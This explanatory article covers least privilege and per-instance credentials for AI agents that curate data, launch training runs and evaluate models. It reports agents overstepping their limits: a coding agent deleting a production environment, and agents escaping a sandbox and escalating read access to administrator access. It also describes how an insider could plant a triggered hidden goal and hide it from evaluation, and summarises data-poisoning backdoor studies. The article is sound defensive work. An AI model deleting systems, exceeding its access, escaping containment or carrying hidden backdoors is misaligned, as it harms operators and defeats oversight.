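# Role-scoped credentials and least privilege for AI agents in training infrastructure

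## Training pipelines, agents and limits on access

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its next step and software tools to carry it out. The term has no settled definition, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes a system that uses external tools to pursue goals "on behalf of a user". AI developers increasingly use agents to help build new models by sorting training data, starting training runs and testing the resulting models.

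Role-scoped credentials are one safeguard for that arrangement. Each running agent gets its own identity and a credential that gives access only to the files and commands needed for one type of work. This keeps agents that prepare data from rewriting test results and agents that run tests from altering the data. The aim is to prevent any single agent from both changing a model's goals and hiding the change. Whether this works depends a good deal on where in the training process a model acquires its behaviour.

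### From data to release

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes this process in what it acknowledges are simplified terms. A developer builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a large unstructured dataset, and then brings out particular abilities with techniques such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards the better attempts. These phases can blur together, as the post acknowledges. The post leaves out how developers choose the data beforehand and test the model afterwards, and both steps matter when determining who can change a model.

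Data curation determines what a model has the chance to learn. Curators collect text, remove duplicates and low-quality text, and decide how much weight each source should have. For fine-tuning, they also select or write examples of how the model should answer. A fine-tuning set is far smaller than a pretraining corpus and its examples demonstrate behaviour directly, so changing a small part of it can matter a great deal.

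The training run turns the data into a model. Whoever launches a run supplies a configuration file that names the datasets, the starting model, the length of the training and, for reinforcement learning, the scoring program. This file determines whether the run uses the dataset a curator carefully prepared or another one, and a different scoring program would push the same model towards different conduct. The run saves copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, as it proceeds.

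In evaluation, people or programs test a checkpoint. Some tests measure ability, and others look for conduct the developer does not want, such as helping with a crime or deceiving a user. Testing does not change the weights, but it determines what the developer believes about the model. It also indirectly affects the model's behaviour, because teams choose between checkpoints partly on their scores.

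Release puts one checkpoint into use, inside or outside the company. Someone decides, based on the evaluation report, that the model is fit to run, and someone loads the weights onto the serving machines, along with standing instructions and filters that further shape its answers. An error at this stage can undo good work from earlier stages, for instance if the released checkpoint differs from the one the evaluators tested.

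The stages connect through files. Curation produces a dataset for the training run, the run produces a checkpoint for evaluation, and evaluation produces a report for the people who decide on release. These files and the run configuration are the artefacts of training. Most questions about access concern who can read, replace or approve one of them.

### Planting a goal and keeping it hidden

An insider at an AI company might want a coding model to leave a subtle weakness in the software it writes for one firm's customers, while writing sound software for everyone else. Such a hidden goal is a disposition that the developer never approved and that does not show in the model's ordinary behaviour.

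An insider who wants a model to write flawed code must first train that behaviour into the weights, perhaps with doctored fine-tuning examples or a scoring program that rewards the flawed code. The plan can still fail at evaluation, because a competent evaluator will notice flaws in answers to ordinary test questions. The insider can make the behaviour rarer by tying it to a cue, such as a firm's name, but then needs to know that no test contains the cue. Otherwise, somebody must drop the test that does, edit the report or give the evaluators a clean checkpoint in place of the real one. Each of these steps requires knowledge of the evaluation stage or access to it.

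An evaluator with bad intentions, by contrast, can suppress a result, but she has nothing to suppress unless someone has tampered with the model.

Sabotaging a training pipeline was harder when different people handled different stages. A data engineer who slipped in bad examples would not ordinarily write the tests, and might have only a rough idea of what they covered. To tamper with both the data and the tests, the engineer would need an accomplice, and anyone they approached might report them. Innocent colleagues could also obstruct the plan by asking why a dataset had grown or why a test had vanished from the report.

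The division between stages probably owed more to specialisation than to any security plan, and a lone researcher on a small project may always have done every stage herself. How well the division protects against an insider also depends on the evaluation at the end. If no test checks for anything resembling the planted behaviour, the insider can succeed by tampering with the data alone, without having to fool anyone downstream.

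### Agents at every stage

Agents weaken the division because they let one person do what used to take several. In August 2026, by the company's own count, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reported the figure in *AI's role in building AI surging?*, citing Anthropic's September post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The figure covers research and engineering in general, so it does not show how many of those agents touched a training run.

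Outsiders have little information for checking such numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access for an evaluation group, but it covered the speed of research rather than the number of agents. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

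The ratio of agents to people matters more for the division of labour than the total number of agents. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), a newsletter on Anthropic's study of its own staff, reports that by August the agents that employees direct were working six hours for every human hour. The agents also need less direction than before. Anthropic rates 26 per cent of its AI research and development as work that its model Claude "leads", up from under 1 per cent in February. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains that "leads" means a person describes the job in broad terms and then supervises, while the AI does most of it from start to finish. For work of that kind, a researcher who once had to ask the data team for a dataset and the evaluation team for a test can ask two agents instead.

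Models have also shown some of the necessary skill in public tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published study's findings from its code and data. Success rates were roughly 20 per cent in 2024, and models had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Rerunning an experiment is close to the daily work of launching and evaluating training runs, though it is easier than designing one.

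Anthropic says that an automated monitor checks all the agents' actions on the platform before they execute. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most pressing cases go to a human. People therefore see very little of what the agents do. This is a reason to limit each agent's access in advance, so that fewer harmful actions are possible and less depends on monitoring.

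Agents can also pose a threat themselves. The Frontier Model Forum defines an insider threat as the potential for an insider to harm an organisation's data or systems, intentionally or not, through authorized access or inside knowledge, and it counts agents deployed within an organisation as possible insider threats. An agent might misread its instructions or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, which is known as prompt injection. Limits on access therefore have to protect against agents that misbehave even when the researcher using them is honest, as well as against researchers who misuse agents that work correctly.

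### Ana and run R17

In a hypothetical example, Ana is a researcher at an AI developer, in charge of a training run called R17. She can start a curation agent, a launching agent and an evaluation agent for that run.

Each of the three is an agent instance, which is one running copy of an agent, started for a task. They may well all run on the same language model. A permission attached to the model would then apply to all three, so the limits apply to each instance instead. Each instance works in a role, which is a named set of permissions for one kind of work. For example, the curation role permits writing to R17's dataset, and the evaluation role permits writing R17's evaluation report. An instance shows who it is or what it may do by presenting a credential, such as a certificate or a token. A token is a signed, usually short-lived statement of who may do what, where and until when. The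 launcher, the service that starts the agents, obtains their credentials.

When Ana's curation agent asks the company's storage service to save a new file in R17's dataset, the request goes through three steps. First, the agent states which instance it is (identification). The service then checks the agent's credential to confirm that identity (authentication). Finally, it checks whether the curation role includes permission to write to that dataset (authorization). The role includes it, so the service saves the file. If the same agent later asks to edit R17's evaluation report, identification and authentication succeed as before, but authorization fails because the curation role does not include permission to edit that report.

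None of this is specific to AI. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) treat identification, authentication and authorization as necessary foundations for any control of agents. They mostly ask industry how to apply the three to agents.

Least privilege, the rule for deciding how much a role should contain, gives each person or program only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists it as one of eight design principles for protecting computer systems. The paper expanded a 1974 article in which, according to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Saltzer listed five principles he saw at work in Multics, an early multi-user system.

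The rule is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. An ordinary program does much the same thing each time, so an engineer can list what it needs, but an agent works out its own steps. Ana's curation agent may discover halfway through the job that some files are in an odd format and that it needs a conversion tool nobody thought to allow. Booth and colleagues consider it an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment. One possible answer is to grant a permission when a task requires it and revoke it immediately afterwards, which the Frontier Model Forum calls adaptive least privilege. In its brief, the Forum lists this among the problems that need more research and warns that it could make agents less useful for recurring work. It is therefore tempting to make roles a little too wide so that the work does not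 stall.

Separation of duties divides a sensitive process so that no one person can complete it alone, as when one clerk enters a payment and another has to approve it. Least privilege instead limits each holder of permissions to what that holder needs. Two accounts can both have very narrow permissions and still provide no separation of duties if the same person controls them.

Ana's agents can fully satisfy the first rule, which limits the damage from a prompt injection. If one compromises her curation agent, the attacker can reach R17's dataset but not the evaluation report. But Ana herself could be the insider. She could tell the curation agent to include some examples that mention a certain firm, tell the launching agent to train on the result, and ask the evaluation agent to run a set of tests in which the firm never appears. Each agent would stay within its role, and every authorization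 check would pass. An agent might refuse an odd instruction, but Ana writes the instructions and can make each one look routine. If one instance refuses, she can start another.

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and so "the unit of accountability" within it. It defines a user, more loosely, as the individual who answers for some set of activities. By these definitions, Ana's three agents are three principals, and she is the one user who answers for them. The glossary has a term for a principal that several individuals share, the protection group, but none for several principals that answer to one individual. Newer identity frameworks have a related problem. According to the Frontier Model Forum, their designers assumed a single authenticated principal, either a human or a fixed machine identity. Booth and colleagues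 are still asking how to bind an agent's identity to a human's.

On paper, R17 divides labour much as the old arrangement did, with separate identities for curation, launching and evaluation. In the old arrangement, an insider who wanted to cross from one stage to the next had to win over another person, whereas Ana only has to start another agent. If one person started all three agents, it is unclear what their three identities separate.

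## How an agent instance gets a credential for one role

Each of Ana's agents gets its identity and permissions through a sequence of checks, which starts when she asks for an agent and ends when the agent's token expires. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this without new protocols. It treats an agent as a workload, meaning a piece of running software, and combines standards that companies already use for other workloads. The paper is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, so details may change.

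### Starting the agent

Ana signs in to the launcher, preferably with a method that a fake login page cannot capture, such as a passkey, and asks for a curation agent for R17. The launcher checks whether she may start agents in the curation role and whether she may do so for R17. Later checks apply to the process she started, not to Ana, so whoever controls the launcher's rules can undermine them all.

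If Ana has permission, the launcher starts a new process and chooses an identifier for it. A common format comes from SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for naming software and verifying those names. A SPIFFE identifier looks like a web address, with the trust domain (the organisation or environment whose root keys verify the name) followed by the workload's name. The curation agent's identifier might be `spiffe://lab.example/r17/curation/7c2e`, where `7c2e` identifies this running copy. The identifier is not secret and anyone could type it, so it does not prove the process's identity by itself.

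### Proving what is running

SPIRE, a program that implements the SPIFFE standard, identifies a new process through attestation, which means it gathers evidence about the machine and the process and compares it with a list that somebody registered in advance. The launcher therefore doesn't have to give the process a password, which something would have to deliver and keep safe. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* sets out the steps.

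SPIRE checks the machine first. Every machine runs a small SPIRE program, which I call the "node program" because the documentation's name for it, "agent", could be confused with an AI agent. When the node program starts, it sends a central SPIRE server evidence of which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, this can be an identity document from Amazon, which the server checks with Amazon. On a company's own hardware, it can be a key in a security chip. If the evidence is valid, the server gives the node program its own identity and sends it the registration entries for the workloads on that machine.

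A registration entry pairs an identifier with the properties a process must have to receive it. For Ana's agent, the launcher might register the identifier ending in `7c2e` for a process running on a particular machine under a particular user account.

The curation agent then contacts the node program over a local connection and requests its own identity. It presents no password or key, because the SPIFFE specification, *Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone*, deliberately leaves out any login at this step. The node program queries the operating system to find out which process is calling. It then looks up facts about that process, such as the account it runs under and the location of its program file, and returns the identity only if these facts match an entry.

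If an agent uses its own account to run commands the model writes, those commands share many of the agent's properties, so they might match the same SPIRE entry and collect the same identity. Kasselman and colleagues require that the model have no access to the agent's credentials, so that a prompt injection cannot make it use or reveal them. To meet that requirement with SPIRE, a developer would probably have to run the model's commands under a separate account or in a separate container. SPIFFE relies on workloads being isolated well enough that one cannot steal another's credentials, but it does not provide that isolation.

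Attestation based on a matching account and file location shows that the expected program is running in the expected place, but not which model the program is calling. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from an industry group with contributors from Google, Amazon and Meta, lists among its threats an attacker who swaps the approved model for another while the agent keeps its credentials. For agents whose tasks need more assurance, the paper recommends a signed manifest that records the code's version, its signer and its hash, a fingerprint that changes whenever the code does. A check while the agent runs then confirms that the loaded code matches the manifest. The strongest version uses a protected area of the processor, which generates the agent's key and produces evidence tying that key to the code inside.

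Even this attestation evidence covers only the agent's software, not its instructions. If Ana starts one curation agent with honest instructions and another with instructions to plant a hidden goal, both will pass in the same way.

Once the process has passed, SPIRE gives it an identity document, which is either an X.509 certificate or a JSON Web Token (JWT). An X.509 certificate is the format websites use to prove who they are, and it comes with a private key. A JWT is a signed piece of text. SPIFFE advises using certificates wherever possible, because an attacker who copies a JWT in transit can reuse it to impersonate the workload. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists default lifetimes of one hour for a certificate and five minutes for a JWT. CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* explains that short lifetimes limit the damage from theft, because a thief cannot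 reuse a stolen key after it expires.

The node program renews the identity as long as the registration entry exists, so the launcher should delete the entry when the agent finishes. SPIRE can remove entries after a set time, but SPIFFE warns that this is for managing data, not for security.

### From identity to permission

The certificate identifies the calling process but doesn't specify what that process may do. Under OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets an app use someone's account on another service without their password, a central authorization server decides what a program may do and issues it an access token. The program then presents the token to the service it needs to use. If the storage service and others kept their own lists of agents and permissions instead, somebody would have to update every service each time an agent started.

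Ana's curation agent connects to the company's authorization server, authenticates with its new certificate and requests a token. The server rejects any request that exceeds what its rule allows for a curation agent on R17. In the simplest version, the token names only the agent. It can also name Ana, and there is more than one way to do that.

OAuth's original way to limit a token is the scope, a short label such as `dataset:write`. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, explains that a scope is adequate for a request like reading a user's profile, but not for a payment of 45 euros to one particular merchant, or for reading one directory and writing to one file in it. Similarly, `dataset:write` would let the curation agent write to any dataset in the storage service, not just those belonging to R17. The company could create a new label for each run,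 but the number of labels would grow with every run and every combination of permissions.

Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, replaces the label with a structured list. Each entry must have a type, and it can also specify actions, locations, kinds of data and the identifier of a single resource. An entry grants every combination of the values it lists. Suppose the curation agent needs to read R17's source documents and write to its dataset. One entry with two actions (read and write) and two kinds of data (source documents and dataset) would grant all four combinations. The agent could then overwrite the source documents, which are the evidence of what it had to work from. Two entries, one for reading the documents and one for writing to the dataset, would grant only the permissions it needs.

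The extension standardises the form of the list but not the meaning of the words in it. As Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge, permission to write includes permission to read in some services and not in others, so there is no standard way to tell which of two requests is narrower. An AI developer has to write its own comparison rules for its storage, training and evaluation services. If "write" in the storage service also allows deletion, the curation agent can delete data even though its token doesn't mention deletion. The standard does require the authorization server to reject a request that contains a field it does not know, so a misspelt restriction causes an error instead of being ignored.

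### The curation agent's token for R17

If the authorization server issues the token at 14:00, its contents might look like this:

| Field | Value | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The company's authorization server | Tokens from any other source |
| `client_id` | Curation instance `7c2e` on R17 | Passing off one instance's actions as another's |
| `aud` (audience) | The storage service | Use at any other service, such as the one that starts training runs |
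| `authorization_details`, entry 1 | Read R17's source documents | Reading other runs' documents, or changing R17's |
| `authorization_details`, entry 2 | Write to R17's dataset | Writing to another run's dataset or to R17's evaluation report |
| `exp` (expiry) | 14:10 | Use after ten minutes |
| `cnf` (confirmation) | Fingerprint of the agent's public key | Use by someone who has copied the token but not the key |

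The authorization server signs the whole token, so nobody can alter a field without invalidating the signature. The token has no scope field because Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that a service use either scopes or detailed permissions, but not both.

When the agent tries to save a file, the storage service checks the token's signature, issuer, audience and expiry time. It then requires proof that the agent holds the right key, and finally compares the request with the two permission entries. The service can do all this locally or call the authorization server to check whether the token is still active. Local checking avoids the extra call, but the service will then accept a token revoked a minute ago.

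Some of these checks overlap, and how much each one matters depends on how the company arranges its systems. If evaluation reports have their own service, the audience field alone keeps the curation agent's token out. If reports and datasets share a storage service, the token passes the audience check for both, and only the permission entries protect R17's report.

The `cnf` field protects against token theft. An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has it. Proof of possession ties the token to a private key that never leaves the agent's side. The agent can prove it has the key when it opens a connection, using mutual TLS, in which both ends present certificates, or it can sign each request separately, using DPoP. Someone who finds the token in a log file can't use it without the key.

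Each method has a gap. Kasselman and colleagues point out that company networks often have a proxy or gateway that ends one secure connection and opens another, which breaks the link between the agent's certificate and the request. Signatures on individual requests still work through a proxy, but an attacker who captures a signed request may be able to send it again unless the signature covers that specific request and expires quickly. Neither method helps against an attacker who controls the agent through prompt injection, because the agent will attach the token and sign with the right key on the attacker's behalf.

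From 14:10 the storage service refuses the token. If the agent still has work to do, it requests another, and the authorization server can apply any rule that has changed since it issued the old one. The ten-minute lifetime fits the Coalition for Secure AI's recommendation of seconds to minutes for tokens that carry delegated authority.

However, someone who steals the agent's certificate and key can keep requesting new tokens until the certificate expires, which could take most of an hour under SPIRE's default settings. Ana's agents can also keep renewing their tokens if she loses her access to R17 halfway through the afternoon, because the launcher checked her access at the start and renewals depend on the agent's identity, not hers. When she loses access, someone also has to stop her agents or withdraw their identities.

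### One identity per model, function or instance

The identifier ending in `7c2e` belongs to a single running instance, but a company could instead issue one identity for a whole model or function. The Coalition for Secure AI describes identities at all three levels, and the choice determines what a service or an investigator can tell apart.

A per-model identity belongs to one version of a model. The Coalition's example is a fraud-detection model that serves several customers. If Ana's three agents shared a model, they would be indistinguishable to every service, and each would have the permissions of all three. Having a separate identity for each version helps a developer who finds a flaw in one version cut off everything that runs on it.

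With one identity per function, all agents that do the same job share an identity. The Coalition suggests separate identities for reconciling bills and for automating customer support, and a training pipeline could have one each for curation, launching and evaluation. This is the coarsest level of identity at which role limits work. If someone later found doctored examples in R17's dataset, the company could tell from the log that a curation agent had written them, but not which one, and it could not cut off that agent without stopping all the other curation agents. The authorization server also could not use the identity to limit an agent to R17, because the curation agents on all other runs would have the same one.

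Giving each instance its own identity solves these problems, because the company can then restrict, trace and stop each copy separately. The company still cannot tell from these identities whether two copies answer to the same person, as Ana's copies do.

The Coalition's advice on when to use per-instance identities is not entirely consistent. One of its core principles is that each running instance should have its own identity, while an appendix recommends this for sensitive or regulated data. An AI developer's training data and evaluation results are presumably sensitive enough to warrant separate identities under either recommendation. SPIFFE leaves the choice open. It defines a workload as software with a single purpose, possibly with many running instances that all do the same task, so a standard setup may well give all curation agents one shared identity. To give them separate identities,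 the launcher has to assign each copy a property that SPIRE can recognise, such as its own user account.

The number of certificates needed seems a weak reason for agents to share identities. If a company ran 30,000 agents at once, the number Anthropic reported for August, and renewed each certificate hourly, its servers would issue about eight certificates a second. SPIRE's default settings allow 500 certificate requests a second from a single network address, according to SPIFFE, though this is a configured limit and not a measurement of what the server can handle.

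The Coalition for Secure AI nevertheless includes a pattern, called a "crew", in which agents that work together share one service account (an account for software rather than a person) with an added field that names the group. The account's keys sit in protected hardware and change regularly. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the same paper's warning that shared accounts obscure who acted, and with its instruction to organisations to eliminate them in the first phase of adoption.

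A crew does more harm when its agents have different roles. If ten curation agents divide up R17's source documents and share an account, the company loses the record of which agent wrote which file, but all ten still have only the curation role. If Ana's curation, launching and evaluation agents form a crew, their account needs the permissions of all three roles, so any one of them could doctor the data and rewrite the report.

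### Shortcuts that defeat the scheme

This setup takes time, and a team in a hurry can get an agent working without it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes the shortcuts organisations take. It draws on conversations with industry and public comments on the draft by Booth and colleagues. The post calls some of these practices common but gives no figures, so it is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it happens.

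The crudest shortcut is to share credentials. If Ana gives the curation agent her own login, its requests to the storage service appear to come from her. The agent has no identity of its own for SPIRE to attest or for the authorization server to restrict, and the log records its work as hers. Investigators then cannot tell what she did from what the agent did. Ana cannot show that a mistake was not hers, and she could also blame the agent for something she did herself.

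Another option is to give the agent a long-lived API key, a fixed string of characters that a service accepts in place of a login. The key does not prove who is using it. It also tends to give access to everything the service offers, and people leave such keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. Kasselman and colleagues reject static keys outright as a form of agent identity. The Coalition for Secure AI accepts API keys for simple, predictable, low-stakes calls, but an agent that writes training data does not fit that description.

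Replacing the keys with modern tokens does not necessarily narrow an agent's access. A company can attest every instance and issue tokens that last ten minutes, yet still give each token permission for the whole storage service. NIST expects agents to make this problem worse, since an agent that improvises with broad access can delete entire datasets. Even an agent with narrow permissions may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. Ana's curation agent, for example, could find an old key to the evaluation service in a log file. The limits on a role therefore depend partly on how well the company has cleaned up credentials it never meant the agent to have.

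Many people also run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts. This is convenient, but it combines most of the other problems. The agent acts as the user, with access to everything the user can reach, including any keys stored in local files, and the company has no central record that the agent exists. If Ana ran her three agents this way, the company's services would attribute all their activity to her. NIST does not expect local agents to go away. It suggests running them in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what they can access, or inside a secured program that constrains them from the start.

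### The Kiro outage at Amazon

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025 may be an example of an agent acting with its operator's permissions. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes. Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours.

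The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. Such changes would normally have required a second person's approval, but the engineers did not need it. Amazon employees said a different tool, Amazon Q Developer, had contributed to another outage. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

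In a rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It said the disruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts.

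The two accounts differ on whether AI caused the outage, but in both, someone's permissions were too broad. Amazon's argument that any tool could have done the same is reasonable, and it is also a good reason to give agents their own permissions. If Kiro had held a credential without permission to delete that environment, the deletion would have failed, whether the agent or the engineer made the bad decision.

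However, a separate credential would have helped only if its role had the right permissions, and the role at AWS was broader than people thought. An authorization server that issues tokens from such a role will put the excess permissions into every token, even if each token is correctly signed and expires quickly. Kiro's default of asking first is not a dependable substitute for a correctly scoped role, since NIST warns that people who get too many approval requests start to click "allow" without thinking.

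After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This brings in a second person, which a narrower token would not have done. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule applies when an agent needs access.

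## What curation, launching and evaluation agents need to do

The authorization server can enforce only the permissions that someone has written into each role. For R17, whoever writes the roles must decide what the curation, launching and evaluation agents may do with each artefact and with the related machines and decisions. The table below is a hypothetical example, not any developer's actual policy.

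### A permission table for R17

"Read" means seeing or copying the contents, "write" means adding to or changing them, and "execute" means running something. Executing a checkpoint means sending the model questions and receiving its answers, without access to the weights. The developer keeps held-out tests out of the training data so that the model cannot memorise the answers.

| Role | Raw data | Curated datasets | Training code | Run configuration | Compute | Checkpoints | Held-out tests | Evaluation reports | Release decision |
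|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curation | read | read, write | none | none | execute | none | none | none | none |
| Launching | none | read | read, execute | read, write | execute | none | none | none | none |
| Evaluation | none | none | none | read | execute | execute | read, execute | read, write | none |

Other staff maintain the raw data, the training code and the held-out tests, and no agent in these roles can change them. A person decides on release. The training job is a separate process with its own identity. It reads the dataset and saves the checkpoints, so the launching agent doesn't need access to the weights. To resume a crashed run, the agent only has to name the checkpoint to start from.

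Several cells in the table could reasonably be filled in differently. In the earlier example, the curation agent's token let it write to R17's dataset but not read it. That is probably too strict, because an agent that removes duplicates has to compare new files with the ones it has already saved.

The curation agent may start data-processing jobs, the launching agent may start training jobs, and the evaluation agent may start test jobs, although the compute column looks the same for all three. A real policy would need a separate entry for each kind of job, and preferably separate machines.

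Curators normally search the training data for test questions, because a model that has seen the answers scores well without being more capable. A curation agent would have to read the held-out tests to do this directly, and a malicious agent would then know which situations its planted behaviour had to avoid. The table therefore gives the agent no access to the tests. A separate service could hold them and remove matching documents. That service should probably not report each match to the agent, because the agent could then learn what the tests contain by submitting guesses.

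The launching agent can use the training error and a separate validation set, rather than evaluation reports, to choose settings for the next run. Evaluation scores could also help it choose better settings, but if it kept adjusting them to raise the same score, the test would gradually become part of training and no longer be usefully held out.

The evaluation agent should have no access to the curated dataset, even though it might find doctored examples there. The dataset contains text from strangers, and perhaps from a dishonest curator, and some of it could carry a prompt injection. A different agent that cannot edit the report could audit the data with less risk. The evaluation agent can read the run configuration, which is short and has a fixed format, because its report should record which data and starting model produced the checkpoint.

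Finally, the evaluation agent should have permission to add new versions of a report but not to replace old ones. Otherwise it could run the tests, delete a bad result and try again.

### Where the roles overlap

The launching agent controls the run configuration, which gives it much of the curator's power. The configuration sets the data mixture, the share of training data that comes from each dataset. The launching agent could halve the weight of the examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests, or repeat one file fifty times, without changing any files in R17's dataset.

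Splitting the configuration file is better than taking away the launching agent's write access to it, which would leave that agent with little to do. The curation agent would fix the datasets and their proportions in a signed list, the launching agent would set technical values such as the number of machines, and the training service would refuse to start a run that departed from the list. For reinforcement learning, the launching agent could choose only from scoring programs that somebody else had approved. Some technical settings would still affect which data the model trains on. For instance, if the most important examples come at the end of the run, stopping it early has the same effect as deleting them.

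An agent that can put its own code into a job effectively has the job's permissions as well as its own. This makes code harder to contain than configuration, because a job can use whatever the cluster lets it reach. If training and evaluation jobs share a cluster and a storage account, a training job may be able to open the held-out tests even if the launching agent's token doesn't allow it.

This is why the launching agent has no write access to the training code in the table. Researchers would probably resent this restriction most, since a lot of research consists of changing that code. The company could let agents experiment freely on a separate cluster with no route to R17's files, and require a person to review each change before it enters the code that R17 uses.

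Network restrictions do not fully solve the problem either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a restricted evaluation environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. In an August technical report, OpenAI concluded that denying its workloads direct internet access had not been enough, because they could still reach shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links that led outside. Earlier in July, OpenAI had removed shared read-only credentials from workloads after agents exploited a flaw that turned read access into administrator access. A cell marked "read" therefore limits an agent only if the service enforces that limit correctly.

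An evaluation agent may need more than permission to query the checkpoint. Anthropic points out that testers can reliably measure many planted behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code, only after fine-tuning the model for the task. An agent looking for such behaviours therefore needs to train the model, which requires access to the weights, training code and more powerful machines.

An evaluation agent does not need to change the checkpoint that the company might release, even to test how the model behaves after fine-tuning. A separate service could make a disposable copy, fine-tune it as the agent instructs and let the agent query the result. Before release, someone should check that the hash of the chosen checkpoint matches the one in the evaluation report, so that nobody can substitute the copy for the original.

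Debugging gives every role a reason to seek wider access. Suppose R17's training error jumps halfway through the run. The launching agent can read the dataset and may find garbled text in it, but it would have to open the raw document to tell whether the source was garbled or the curation agent damaged it. If a test score suddenly falls to zero, the evaluation agent may have reason to read the training code to see whether the model learned a different answer format. A curation agent asked to improve a weak score will have reason to look at the questions the model got wrong.

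Each of these requests is sensible, but if the company grants all of them permanently, the three roles will end up with much the same permissions. Often an agent can hand the problem to another agent instead. For example, the launching agent can report the name of the garbled file, and a curation agent can compare it with the source. This takes longer, and the second agent may lack the context to understand what went wrong, but neither agent needs more access.

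### What one role can do alone

Each role can still do harm even if the table is perfectly enforced. The launching agent could choose settings that weaken the model's safety training. Training sometimes produces unwanted behavior by accident, and the evaluation agent could hide it. The curation agent probably has the most opportunity to do harm because it writes the text the model learns from, and research suggests that a small amount of text might be enough.

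Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many malicious documents it takes to plant a behaviour in a model. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

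Larger models in the main comparison also received more clean text, about 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier work assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. The study tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

To measure the attack's success, the team compared the perplexity of the models' answers to 300 prompts with and without the phrase. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and an increase of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack did not work reliably on any model. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

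The team also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

The figure of 250 may not apply generally. Gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make models write flawed code or ignore their safety training. No one knows whether the pattern continues above 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the gibberish behaviour would survive post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text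 gradually weakened it.

Two 2026 studies of models after post-training found opposite effects of model size. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text that included 0.1 per cent poisoned documents. They then used clean data to train each model as an agent that issues computer commands. The poisoned documents were meant to make the agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared.

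The most successful trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. With it, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts, compared with 13.1 per cent for the smallest agent. A rarer, stranger trigger reached only 10.5 per cent on the largest agent. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they scored about the same as unpoisoned models on ordinary capability tests. An evaluation agent that ran only those tests would have found no sign of the poisoning.

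The experiment set the amount of poison as a share of a fixed body of text, so it does not directly test the claim about a fixed number of documents. A share of 0.1 per cent is more than 200 times the volume of the 250 documents in the earlier study. But Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller shares, and the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model at 0.0005 per cent, which is about 500,000 word fragments, close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents.

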